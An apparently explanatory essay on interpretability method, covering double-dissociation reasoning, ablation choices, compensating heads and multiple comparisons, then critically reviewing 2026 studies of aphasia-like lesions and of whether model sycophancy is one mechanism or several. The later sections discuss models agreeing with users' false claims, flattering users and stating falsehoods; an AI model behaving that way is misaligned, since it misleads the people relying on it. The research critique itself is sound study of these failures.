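Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about dates correctly and 90% of questions about names. A researcher ablates two attention heads, one at a time, and measures both accuracies again:

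| | Date questions | Name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 ablated | 50% | 88% |
| Head 2 ablated | 88% | 50% |

Researchers often call such damage a lesion, a term from neurology. Each row is a single dissociation, because performance drops on one task and hardly changes on the other. Together, the two rows form a double dissociation.

A single dissociation may show only that one task is harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes the psychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. We don't need two reading systems to explain this, because rare words may demand more of the same system. Similarly, if dates require more precision than names, almost any damage to the model could affect the dates first. But then ablating head 2 should also have affected the dates first, and it didn't.

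### Teuber's argument

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, when he asked whether the brain's temporal lobes specialise in telling things apart by sight. Damage to these lobes impairs visual discrimination. Even if it spared discrimination by touch, vision might just be the more vulnerable of the two. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had the opposite problem. Davies sets out the argument roughly as follows:

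1. Patient A's lesion impairs vision, so the area that vision depends on probably includes the site of that lesion.
2. Patient B's lesion spares vision, so this area probably doesn't extend to the site of B's lesion.
3. Patient B's lesion impairs touch, so touch is not just an easier task that survives any damage.

Swapping the two senses gives the same conclusion for touch. Teuber called the pattern conclusive proof, but in 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out that the conclusion does not follow logically, because each step in the argument is only probable.

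Cognitive neuropsychologists later stopped requiring the lesions to be in different places, and used double dissociations to argue for separate components of the mind. According to Davies, they assume that the mind has somewhat independent components, that damage can remove components but not add any, and that all healthy people have the same ones. Someone who ablates a language model doesn't need the last assumption, because they can damage the same model many times and restore it after each test. But the undamaged components may still behave differently after a lesion.

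The method had an early success with memory. H. M. could not retain new facts but could still repeat six digits in a row. Another patient, K. F., could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should have impaired both. When Shallice first heard about K. F., he said that such a case was theoretically impossible. H. M.'s case was compatible with the theory, but K. F.'s was strong evidence against it.

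### What a crossed pattern rules out

We can prove part of what researchers want from a double dissociation. Let r be some quantity that a lesion reduces, such as the amount of stored knowledge the model can reach. Suppose the accuracy on dates, D(r), and the accuracy on names, N(r), depend only on r, and neither falls when r rises. If the two lesions leave r₁ and r₂, with r₁ ≤ r₂, then

D(r₁) ≤ D(r₂) and N(r₁) ≤ N(r₂)

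The ablation that leaves less of r can't give better performance on either task. But in the table of ablated heads, ablating head 1 gives worse performance on dates and better performance on names than ablating the other head, so no single quantity of this kind can explain the results, whatever the shapes of D and N.

This requires comparing the two lesions on each task. Comparing the two tasks after each lesion is not enough, as Shallice showed. Suppose accuracy on dates withstands mild damage and then collapses, while accuracy on names falls steadily:

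| Remaining r | Date questions | Name questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 20% |

The model does better on dates than on names after mild damage, and the reverse after severe damage. One quantity is enough to explain this apparent double dissociation, because performance on both tasks is lower after severe damage than after mild damage.

The proof also assumes that both scores rise with r. Many behaviours of chat models pull in opposite directions instead. For example, a model's general caution could affect how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers safe ones:

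| Caution | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Low (after lesion 1) | 60% | 95% |
| Medium (no lesion) | 95% | 95% |
| High (after lesion 2) | 95% | 50% |

Lesion 1 impairs only the refusals, and lesion 2 impairs only the answers. The lesions produce this perfect double dissociation by shifting a single variable in opposite directions.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which both scores change in the same direction and another in which they change in opposite directions. A single quantity can't produce both results if each score always rises or always falls with it. The caution example fails the test because no change in caution lowers both scores.

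The two attention heads pass the test only because ablating head 1 lowers both accuracies, and accuracy on names drops by just two percentage points. A third lesion that clearly impairs both tasks would provide firmer evidence. For instance, if weakening both heads reduced both accuracies to 70%, a single variable such as caution could not explain the results.

Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a crossed pattern refutes the one-quantity account only if both scores rise with the quantity. A reversed association refutes it even if one score rises and the other falls. But they also disprove Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association requires two independent processes.

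A slightly adjusted version of their counterexample has two processes, p₁ and p₂, where p₂ = 1 − p₁². The first task's score is p₁ + p₂, and the second's is p₁. As p₁ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the first task scores 1, 1.25 and 1, while the second scores 0, 0.5 and 1. The scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions, although p₁ determines p₂. Something similar could happen in an attention head, where more attention to one token leaves less for the others. A reversed association therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer can change one process without changing the other.

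### Two quantities are not always two mechanisms

Two components can produce a double dissociation even if both tasks use both of them. Let m₁ and m₂ be the strengths of the components, each equal to 1 in the undamaged model, and suppose

accuracy on dates = 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₂

accuracy on names = 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₂

Halving m₁ reduces accuracy to 60% on dates and 90% on names, and halving m₂ does the reverse. Davies describes this possibility and a more extreme one, from Shallice, in which there are no distinct components. One patient might be blind at 9° from the centre of gaze and another at 15°. This is a double dissociation, but both parts of the visual field have the same kind of mechanism. Similarly, a model might have a continuous range of neurons for different years, so that one lesion affects medieval dates and another affects modern ones.

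After brain damage, some patients have more trouble with abstract words and others with concrete words, which researchers had taken as evidence of separate systems. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) found the same double dissociation in an artificial network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings and has no separate part for either kind of word. Damage to connections that carry information from the spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to connections that help the network settle on a meaning mainly impaired concrete words.

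Damaging these two sets of connections did have different effects, so the double dissociation reflected a real causal difference. But it would be a mistake to call one of them the system for concrete words. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size could have quite different effects, and that random damage to either set could impair performance on either kind of word. We might therefore learn little about what each set usually does from one carefully chosen pair of lesions.

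In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested such methods on a system whose design engineers already understand. They simulated an early computer chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, and disabling others stopped only Space Invaders. But no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, because each one helps with simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed under those conditions, but not what those transistors do, so the results would be a poor guide to which lesions would stop a fourth game.

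Van Orden, Pennington and Stone objected more broadly in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001) that researchers who look for dissociations already assume the mind has modules. They described how researchers studying reading disorders never settled on which patients were pure cases, and so kept adding criteria and modules. The same could happen with failure subtypes if researchers explained every exception by proposing another subtype.

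Davies replies that a double dissociation was never meant to be a logical proof. Scientists infer the best explanation of all their evidence, so a double dissociation can favour one theory over another without excluding every alternative. Chater agrees with the critics that double dissociation is not a general rule for discovering modules, but thinks that even a single dissociation can be informative if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. For example, some patients can still read familiar words but not invented ones, which is difficult to explain with some connectionist models.

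It is also unclear how well results from small networks apply to large ones, a question that *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* raises about its own experiments. In a small network, a few units may happen to matter much more for one task than for another. In a large network, such differences could average out unless the researcher searches for unusual units.

### Zeros, averages and samples

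Researchers can ablate a component by setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average over a dataset, or replacing it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt (resampled ablation). The choice of method can determine whether a dissociation appears.

Suppose a head outputs 2 on date questions and 0 on name questions, and later layers make mistakes whenever this value is wrong. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, its average output is 1.

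| Ablation | Effect on date questions | Effect on name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 becomes 0 | No change |
| Mean | 2 becomes 1 | 0 becomes 1 |
| Resampled | 2 becomes 0 half the time | 0 becomes 2 half the time |

Zero-ablating the head impairs only the date task, while the other ablation methods can impair both tasks. If a second head had the opposite outputs, the two heads would show a double dissociation, but only under zero ablation.

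But zero is not always the most selective choice. If the head's outputs were 12 and 10, setting them to 0 would remove a large constant that later layers may need for both tasks. Setting them to the average, 11, would keep most of this constant and remove only the difference between dates and names. However, the head never outputs 11, and resampling avoids such values. These methods measure slightly different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. The claim "this head is necessary for dates" is therefore incomplete unless it names the ablation method.

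### Components that compensate

Later components receive different inputs after an ablation, and some may make up for the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right name, describes backup heads that take over part of the work when the usual heads are ablated. Normalisation can have a similar effect because it rescales the residual stream according to its size, so removing one large contribution can amplify the others.

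Compensation is a problem because a double dissociation depends partly on each ablation leaving one task unimpaired. Suppose heads S and T each help with both dates and names. If S has a backup for names only, and T has a backup for dates only, ablating S will impair only dates and ablating T will impair only names. S and T will look specialised, although only their backups are, and the backups do little in the undamaged model.

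A researcher can check for this by saving the suspected backups' outputs from a normal run and holding them at those values during the ablation. If ablating S then also impairs the names task, the model normally relied on S for both tasks.

### A direction through a dormant pathway

Another risk of ablating a direction instead of a whole component is that it can change the behaviour through a pathway the model wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. A direction can combine a part that varies with the behaviour but doesn't affect it with a part that could affect the behaviour but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction can then activate the second part, which changes the behaviour. Studies that remove subspaces to reduce sycophancy also have to rule this out.

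Such directions can even produce a double dissociation. Suppose activations have three coordinates, with invented dates at (1, 0, 0) and invented names at (0, 1, 0). The first two coordinates have no effect on later layers, which produce an invented answer with strength 1 + 2z, where z is the third coordinate. The 1 comes from a single mechanism elsewhere in the model. In normal operation z is always 0, so it plays no part in either failure.

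Ablating the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 by projection moves invented dates from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, −0.5), and their strength falls from 1 to 0. Invented names are perpendicular to this direction, so they don't change. Ablating (0, 1, 1)/√2 instead stops the invented names and leaves the dates unchanged. The two ablations dissociate the failures perfectly, even though one mechanism produces both.

Ablating the parts of these directions separately exposes the problem. Removing the first coordinate has no effect because later layers don't use it, and removing z has no effect because it is already 0. A difference-in-means direction would not include z here, because z doesn't differ between the groups. The risk is greater when a researcher trains a direction to have the largest possible effect on the output.

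### Searching through a thousand heads

Large language models can have more than 1,000 attention heads. Even if none of them affects dates and names differently, a researcher who tests 1,000 heads at the 1% significance level will find about 10 that appear to by chance. If five of those seem specific to dates and five to names, the researcher can pair them into 25 double dissociations.

The effects may also look large. If the difference between a head's effects on the two tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the most extreme of 1,000 heads will typically show a difference of about 10 points. Testing the selected heads on new questions solves most of this problem, because each false result has only a 1% chance of being significant again and would also have to favour the same task.

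Searching for a set of heads makes the problem worse because there are so many possible sets. A researcher who tries enough of them may find one that produces almost any desired pattern on a particular prompt.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Several research groups applied this approach in 2026 to aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting, ungrammatical phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

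*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers trained a classifier, mostly on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, to assign each reply probabilities for five classes, including Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and obvious machine errors. For each type of aphasia, they ranked the attention heads by the classifier's score after ablating each one alone. They then ablated more and more heads until the probability of that type exceeded 50%, and restored any heads whose ablation was unnecessary.

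They found Broca-like lesions for 15 of the 22 model-task combinations and Wernicke-like lesions for 17. They conclude that they could isolate language functions to discrete circuits. However, the method guarantees a crossed pattern on the replies used in the search. The five probabilities add up to 100%, so a lesion that brings Broca's aphasia above 50% must leave Wernicke's below 50%, and vice versa.

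On new prompts, which are a fairer test, the lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 replies. They still damaged language in general. The median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4.

The circuits also overlapped heavily. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times that expected by chance. Heads that made a reply more Broca-like when ablated usually made it more Wernicke-like too. The paper presents both separable functions and overlapping circuits as findings about the models. The overlap is well supported, but the lesion results are weak evidence for separate circuits because the types did not carry over to new prompts.

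Steering gave better evidence of a difference. The researchers computed a direction for each type from the transcripts, chose the layer and strength on one task, then steered seven models on six other prompts. The table shows how many replies received each label from at least one of two experts.

| Steered towards | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
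| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This crossed pattern appeared on prompts that weren't used to choose the settings. The directions had median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, so they pointed mostly the same way. A large shared component that impairs speech and a smaller one that determines the type would explain both the crossed pattern and the high cosines. But steering adds the difference from outside, so the model didn't necessarily have separate mechanisms for the two types.

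In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared a standard transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which has 64 small networks, called experts, in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers fine-tuned both models on transcripts of each type of aphasia and ranked neurons or experts by their contribution to this training. Ablating the top 2% reduced scores on a clinical language test more than ablating the same number at random.

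In the standard model, the effects of the Broca and Wernicke lesions became more similar as the lesions grew. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesions lowered the overall score faster than the Broca lesions did, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of more separable functions. But their curves show only that one score, and the Wernicke lesions may have lowered it faster because they were more damaging in general. To find a dissociation, they would need to compare at least two scores, such as comprehension and naming.

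Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, avoided much of the selection problem by lesioning components systematically instead of searching for a particular result. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero. They used another language model to identify symptoms in the replies and compared attention and MLP lesions at the same layer and severity.

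MLP lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of replies, and attention lesions did so in 56.8%, but the types of symptom differed more clearly. MLP lesions more often made replies unclear or off-topic, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, and the results were similar when they replaced weights with averages instead of zeros.

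The differences were small, however. The rate of unclear meaning, for example, shifted by only 2.2 percentage points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating components in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, perhaps because the other layers compensated. The study gives fairly good evidence that attention and MLP blocks contribute differently to language, but almost every behaviour uses both, so the distinction doesn't divide any failure into subtypes.

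### A more informative test

A researcher testing whether invented dates and invented names have different mechanisms should choose the components using one set of questions and test them on another. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when choosing regions to compare. *Appendix H* of Andy's Brain Book describes a study of pain and cognitive control that took its regions from earlier research, so its own results could not influence the choice. The study also tested for an interaction, meaning that the difference between conditions depended on the region.

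For the two attention heads at the start, the interaction is (88 − 50) − (50 − 88) = 76 percentage points. A researcher has to test the interaction directly, because a significant effect on one task may not differ significantly from a nonsignificant effect on the other.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of a model that names pictures and compared its errors on 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. The correlation across pictures was 0.32 for errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", and 0.11 for errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat". Only the first was significant. The researchers argue that the difference arises because the model has no stage for speech sounds. But the 95% intervals overlap (0.17 to 0.46 and −0.04 to 0.26), so the true correlations may be closer than these estimates. The researchers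 also compare average correlations for groups of errors, but the intervals for those averages reflect variation between repeated runs and omit the uncertainty from using only 175 pictures.

A significant interaction is not enough to show a double dissociation. Each lesion must also impair its own task significantly more than the other lesion does. In the example with mild and severe damage, accuracy fell by 83 points on dates and 45 on names, an interaction of 38 points, even though a single quantity explained all the results.

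The two tasks should also be equally difficult. Equal accuracy before the lesion doesn't guarantee this, because the model may get the names right easily and the dates only barely. Researchers can match difficulty better by choosing questions on which random lesions also reduce accuracy by similar amounts.

Graded lesions help to show whether a double dissociation reflects one underlying quantity or two. The researcher can weaken each component by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, then plot accuracy on dates against accuracy on names. A single quantity can explain the results if all the points lie on one curve that only rises or only falls, but not if the two components produce clearly different curves. The result should also hold with more than one type of ablation and with any suspected backup components held fixed.

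For a failure subtype, the lesion has to stop the failure without making the model incoherent. In the study that searched for aphasia-like lesions, removing the matching aphasia direction from a lesioned model undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but 52 of the resulting replies were machine-like nonsense. Removing a random direction undid almost as many lesions. A researcher who counted only invented dates could likewise mistake nonsense for success, since a model that produces nonsense no longer invents dates. After the lesion, the replies should therefore be correct or at least express uncertainty.

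If two components pass all these tests, a single tendency to guess can't explain both failures. But the components could still be late branches of a common mechanism, like P and Q in the earlier example of sycophancy. Ablating the components that feed into both would show whether invented dates and invented names share an earlier cause.

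## Is sycophancy one failure or several?

Agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user are different behaviours, and models represent them differently, but it is still unclear whether they have different causes. The main evidence that models represent them differently comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, in which Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise are functionally independent behaviours.

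### How the study defines its behaviours

The study classifies replies by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

An answer counted as known if the model gave it at least 2.7 times the probability of any other answer under a neutral prompt and produced it in at least 80% of 50 samples. The questions came from nine datasets, one on arithmetic and eight on facts such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words.

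The researchers created praise by adding a compliment to the reply. They varied the wording and included similar remarks that weren't flattering, such as "That's a passable question." The user claimed to be a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling them brilliant for a question about 18 − 12 would be excessive. The researchers didn't try to separate deserved praise from flattery.

The researchers seem to have written the sycophantic replies themselves, because the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims on these questions. The activations therefore show how a model represents a sycophantic reply it was given, which may differ from what leads it to produce one.

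### From one agreement signal to two

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at the last token of the reply. In the middle layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 in earlier layers. They separated praise by layer 8. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the method almost always distinguished agreement from disagreement, but it sorted the two kinds of agreement correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 93% in the late layers.

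The angles between the directions changed in the same way. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. It fell to 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

The low cosines for praise are weak evidence, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is more informative. The examples and the method stayed the same from layer to layer, so something in the model's processing must have changed.

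### Is the difference only about truth?

A model could produce this pattern without representing sycophancy at all. Suppose it represents only whether the reply agrees with the user and whether the answer is true. Agreement adds a vector a to the activation, and disagreement subtracts it. A true answer adds t, and a false one subtracts it. If the four groups in the grid are equally large, the difference-in-means directions are proportional to

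sycophantic agreement: a − t

genuine agreement: a + t

If a and t are perpendicular, then

cosine = (‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine between the two directions is 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when t is 93% as long. The directions would therefore diverge as the model computed whether the answer was true, and realign if the truth signal later weakened.

The difference between the two kinds of agreement could reflect either whether the model's answer is correct or whether the user's claim is true, because the two always match when the model agrees. Disagreements could separate them, because a model that disagrees can give an incorrect answer when the claim is true. A researcher could check whether the difference between incorrect and correct answers is the same when the model disagrees as when it agrees. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report this comparison.

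The position of the signal also fits an explanation based on truth. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, directions from either of the last two tokens had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on arithmetic and on general claims. One token earlier, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.56. Vennemeyer and colleagues chose the last token because it can summarise the whole reply. But the cause of a false answer has to act before the answer, so a signal that is clear only at the end may be a consequence of the answer.

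They are surprised that a model distinguishes two replies that both repeat the user's answer, and they take this as evidence that sycophancy isn't just a tendency to echo the user. That seems right, but a model that can tell true answers from false ones would make the same distinction. They also say it is still unclear how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty or deception.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether sycophancy is one failure. It reports that the same attention heads write both a direction for lying and one for sycophancy, which suggests that agreeing with a false claim is closely related to stating a falsehood. Those heads are also involved when a model agrees with an opinion, but they then write to a direction perpendicular to the one for factual correctness.

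In contrast, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) found limited overlap between known "truthful" directions and a direction for abandoning a correct answer under pressure. The paper suggests that accuracy and resistance to deference have related but distinct mechanisms. Limited overlap is weak evidence for this, but the paper also found that the influential heads attended especially to the user's expressions of doubt, which a representation of truth alone would not explain.

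### Steering from a floor and a ceiling

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour over all layers, the average of the largest change in another behaviour, and the share of layers they counted as selective.

| Model | Direction | Target effect (points) | Largest cross-effect (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
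| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The cross-effects are mostly small, but the starting rates limited what they could be. Before steering, the models accepted almost no false claims and nearly all the true ones. The researchers therefore steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A single tendency to agree could produce both results, as in this invented example:

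| Tendency to agree | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 60% |
| Normal | 0% | 100% |
| High | 40% | 100% |

Raising the tendency changes only the first rate, because the second can't rise, and lowering it changes only the second, because the first can't fall. The earlier example of caution had the same problem, since one variable produced a perfect double dissociation.

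A harder test largely avoids this problem. It used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without checking whether the model knew the answers. For example, one user guesses that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3 30B's replies agreed with a false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one. The researchers steered at layer 46 with a strength of 32, eight times that used in the main experiment.

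| Steering | Change in sycophantic agreement (points) | Change in genuine agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised acceptance of false claims more than steering towards genuine agreement did, while steering towards genuine agreement raised acceptance of true claims more. The effects are small, but a single tendency to agree could not produce this pattern if strengthening it always increased agreement with both true and false claims.

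Two general properties, agreement (a) and truth (t), could together explain why steering can selectively change agreement with false claims or with true ones. Adding a − t pushes the model to agree and to give a false answer. Accepting a false claim does both, but accepting a true claim means giving a true answer, so the two pushes conflict. Steering along a − t would therefore mainly affect responses to false claims, and steering along a + t would mainly affect responses to true ones. So selective steering is evidence against a single agreement mechanism, but not evidence for a dedicated mechanism of sycophantic agreement.

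Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that steering can also be unselective. Llama 3 8B represented sycophantic and factual agreement in distinct subspaces, but the direction meant to reduce sycophancy projected equally onto both. Steering with it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. We would expect this from a direction close to a, which has the same dot product with a − t as with a + t. A developer could produce such a direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement without balancing true and false claims.

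### Thirteen times or 1.4 times

The study also used SYCON-Bench, in which a user pressures the model over several turns, often without stating a claim directly. One metric is the turn at which the model first gives in, and the other is how often it changes its position.

Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns when steered towards genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues report this as a 13-fold difference. But sycophantic steering added 0.14 changes of position and genuine-agreement steering added 0.10, a ratio of only 1.4.

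The ratio of 13 depends heavily on its small denominator. If the genuine-agreement direction had shifted the first metric by 0.04 turns instead of 0.02, the ratio would have been 6.5. The table also gives no confidence intervals. Its results support a difference between the two directions in when the model gives in, but show little difference in how often it changes its position. Neither metric measures agreement with true claims, so the benchmark can't show whether steering leaves genuine agreement unchanged.

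### What the layer counts and removal tests add

Vennemeyer and colleagues counted a layer as selective if steering at that layer changed the target behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times the largest cross-effect. They treated cross-effects below one point as one point to avoid very large ratios. By this standard, 11% to 63% of layers were selective, depending on the model and behaviour.

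A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the behaviours interfere with each other, because a layer also fails the test if steering has little effect there. This must explain the 11% for praise in Qwen3 4B, where the average cross-effect rounds to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, steering along the praise direction changed another behaviour by 7.9 points on average, more than the 7.1 points by which the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its own target.

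The results therefore show that selective control is possible at some layers, but not that the behaviors are independent throughout the model. The two agreement directions nearly coincide in the early layers, so sycophantic and genuine agreement probably share some early processing. Vennemeyer and colleagues also describe a generic agreement signal that later divides.

They then removed each behaviour's subspace from the activations and checked whether their directions could still detect the behaviours. Removing a behaviour's own subspace reduced its detection to about chance, while the other behaviours stayed detectable in later layers.

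The first result is almost guaranteed, because each subspace was built from the same difference-in-means directions used for detection, and projecting out a direction always reduces scores along it to zero.

The second result mostly follows from the cosines. If w is the direction for one behaviour, removing another direction whose cosine with w is c leaves √(1 − c²) of w's length. For a cosine of 0.07, this is 99.8%, so detection should hardly change. For a cosine of 0.99, it is only 14%, which fits the finding that removing the direction for one kind of agreement made the other kind harder to detect in early layers.

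These tests measure what a researcher can decode, not what the model does. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the other two behaviours' subspaces from each steering vector and could still change the target behaviour selectively. This is better evidence because it concerns the model's output. It shows that the rest of each vector is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model would normally produce the behaviour without the removed parts.

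### Did adding praise as text make it separable?

Praise was probably easy to detect because it was already in the text. A direction computed after a compliment may represent the presence of a compliment in the reply, which a model could recognise early. The varied wording and neutral remarks make it less likely that the direction represents particular words, but it could still represent the meaning of the added sentence.

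The researchers also added compliments independently of whether the reply agreed with the user. This was the right choice for studying how the model represents praise and agreement, because it keeps agreement from affecting the praise direction. But it also removes any natural correlation between the two, which might have revealed a common cause. If a model both agreed and flattered because it predicted what would please the user, that prediction need not appear in its activations for a compliment someone else wrote.

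The steering test also measured praise separately from agreement. The model had to complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, which a classifier rated as negative, neutral or positive. The score reflects how favourably the model describes a user when it has to, not how often it praises users unprompted. It is an average on a scale from −1 to 1, so the praise effects in the table aren't directly comparable with changes in the rate of agreement.

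Even so, the praise direction affected the adjectives but hardly affected agreement in the two Qwen models. On TruthfulQA, it changed both kinds of agreement by at most 0.2 points. Adding praise therefore does not seem to make these models more agreeable. This is good evidence that praise and agreement are controlled separately at a late stage, but steering bypasses the earlier steps where a common cause would act.

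Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no natural benchmark for praise and used only linear methods on the residual stream. They chose simple, controlled data to avoid confounds, and they argue that separability in this setting is enough to reject a fully unified account of sycophancy. It does rule out the strongest version, in which one direction controls all sycophantic behavior, but it is compatible with an account in which the behaviors have a common source and separate outputs.

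Separate directions also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without distinguishing its forms. A mean difference computed from examples of several forms overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so it can shift them all. A common source for these behaviours would also explain why the steering worked.

### Three factors under one construct

Behavioural research gives some support to both sides. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people in three studies to read conversations between users and chatbots and rate the chatbots. The final scale has eight items, which fall into three groups:

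- **Uncritical agreement:** for example, supporting the user's viewpoint.
- **Obsequiousness:** for example, excessive flattery.
- **Excitement:** for example, enthusiasm about the conversation.

Three factors (obsequiousness, excitement and uncritical agreement) fitted the ratings better than one. People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference to trust. But a general factor accounted for an estimated 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third, so Rehani and colleagues conclude that the three factors share an underlying construct.

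Some of this common factor probably comes from the conversations used in those two studies. The chatbots were instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's views, so agreement and flattery varied together.

We can estimate the effect of combining the two groups of chatbots from the published averages and standard deviations. In the second study, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness had a correlation of 0.61 overall, but about 0.22 within each group if the groups were equally large. In the third study, the correlation falls from 0.49 to about 0.27. The remaining correlation could come from the chatbots themselves, or from raters who disliked a chatbot and judged it harshly on everything.

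The scale study varied agreement and flattery together, and the experiments with inserted praise varied them independently, so neither shows how often the two occur together when nobody controls them. Rehani and colleagues suggest testing chatbots that are high on one factor and low on the others. A strong general factor in people's ratings would still be evidence only about behaviour, because two separate mechanisms could respond to the same prompts.

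### Sycophancy from personality traits

Another proposal divides sycophancy by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, use HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits. They suggest that different combinations of traits could produce different forms of sycophancy. Flexibility and fearfulness, for instance, might each make someone agree for a different reason.

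Their evidence is preliminary. In small Llama and Qwen models, they compared a sycophancy direction with a direction for each trait, and found that it aligned most with extraversion. They also report a notable correlation with honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty. This is puzzling, because HEXACO describes people low in honesty-humility as flattering others to get what they want. The alignment with extraversion could also come from an enthusiastic writing style. The paper leaves causal tests for later work.

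*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested three motives in Gemma 2 9B: warmth, the pursuit of approval and the avoidance of conflict. They gave the model a persona for each motive, plus a neutral one, and presented 948 situations. A probe identified the persona perfectly from layer 14. Another test added a fifth persona, designed to resist sycophancy, and asked a language model to identify the persona from the replies alone. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

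However, each persona came from a different system prompt, so the probe may have detected the instructions. To rule this out, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without personas, and a new probe separated the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each motive had its own type of scenario, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the type. For example, someone vulnerable sought reassurance in the warmth scenarios, while someone hostile threatened retaliation in the conflict-avoidance scenarios.

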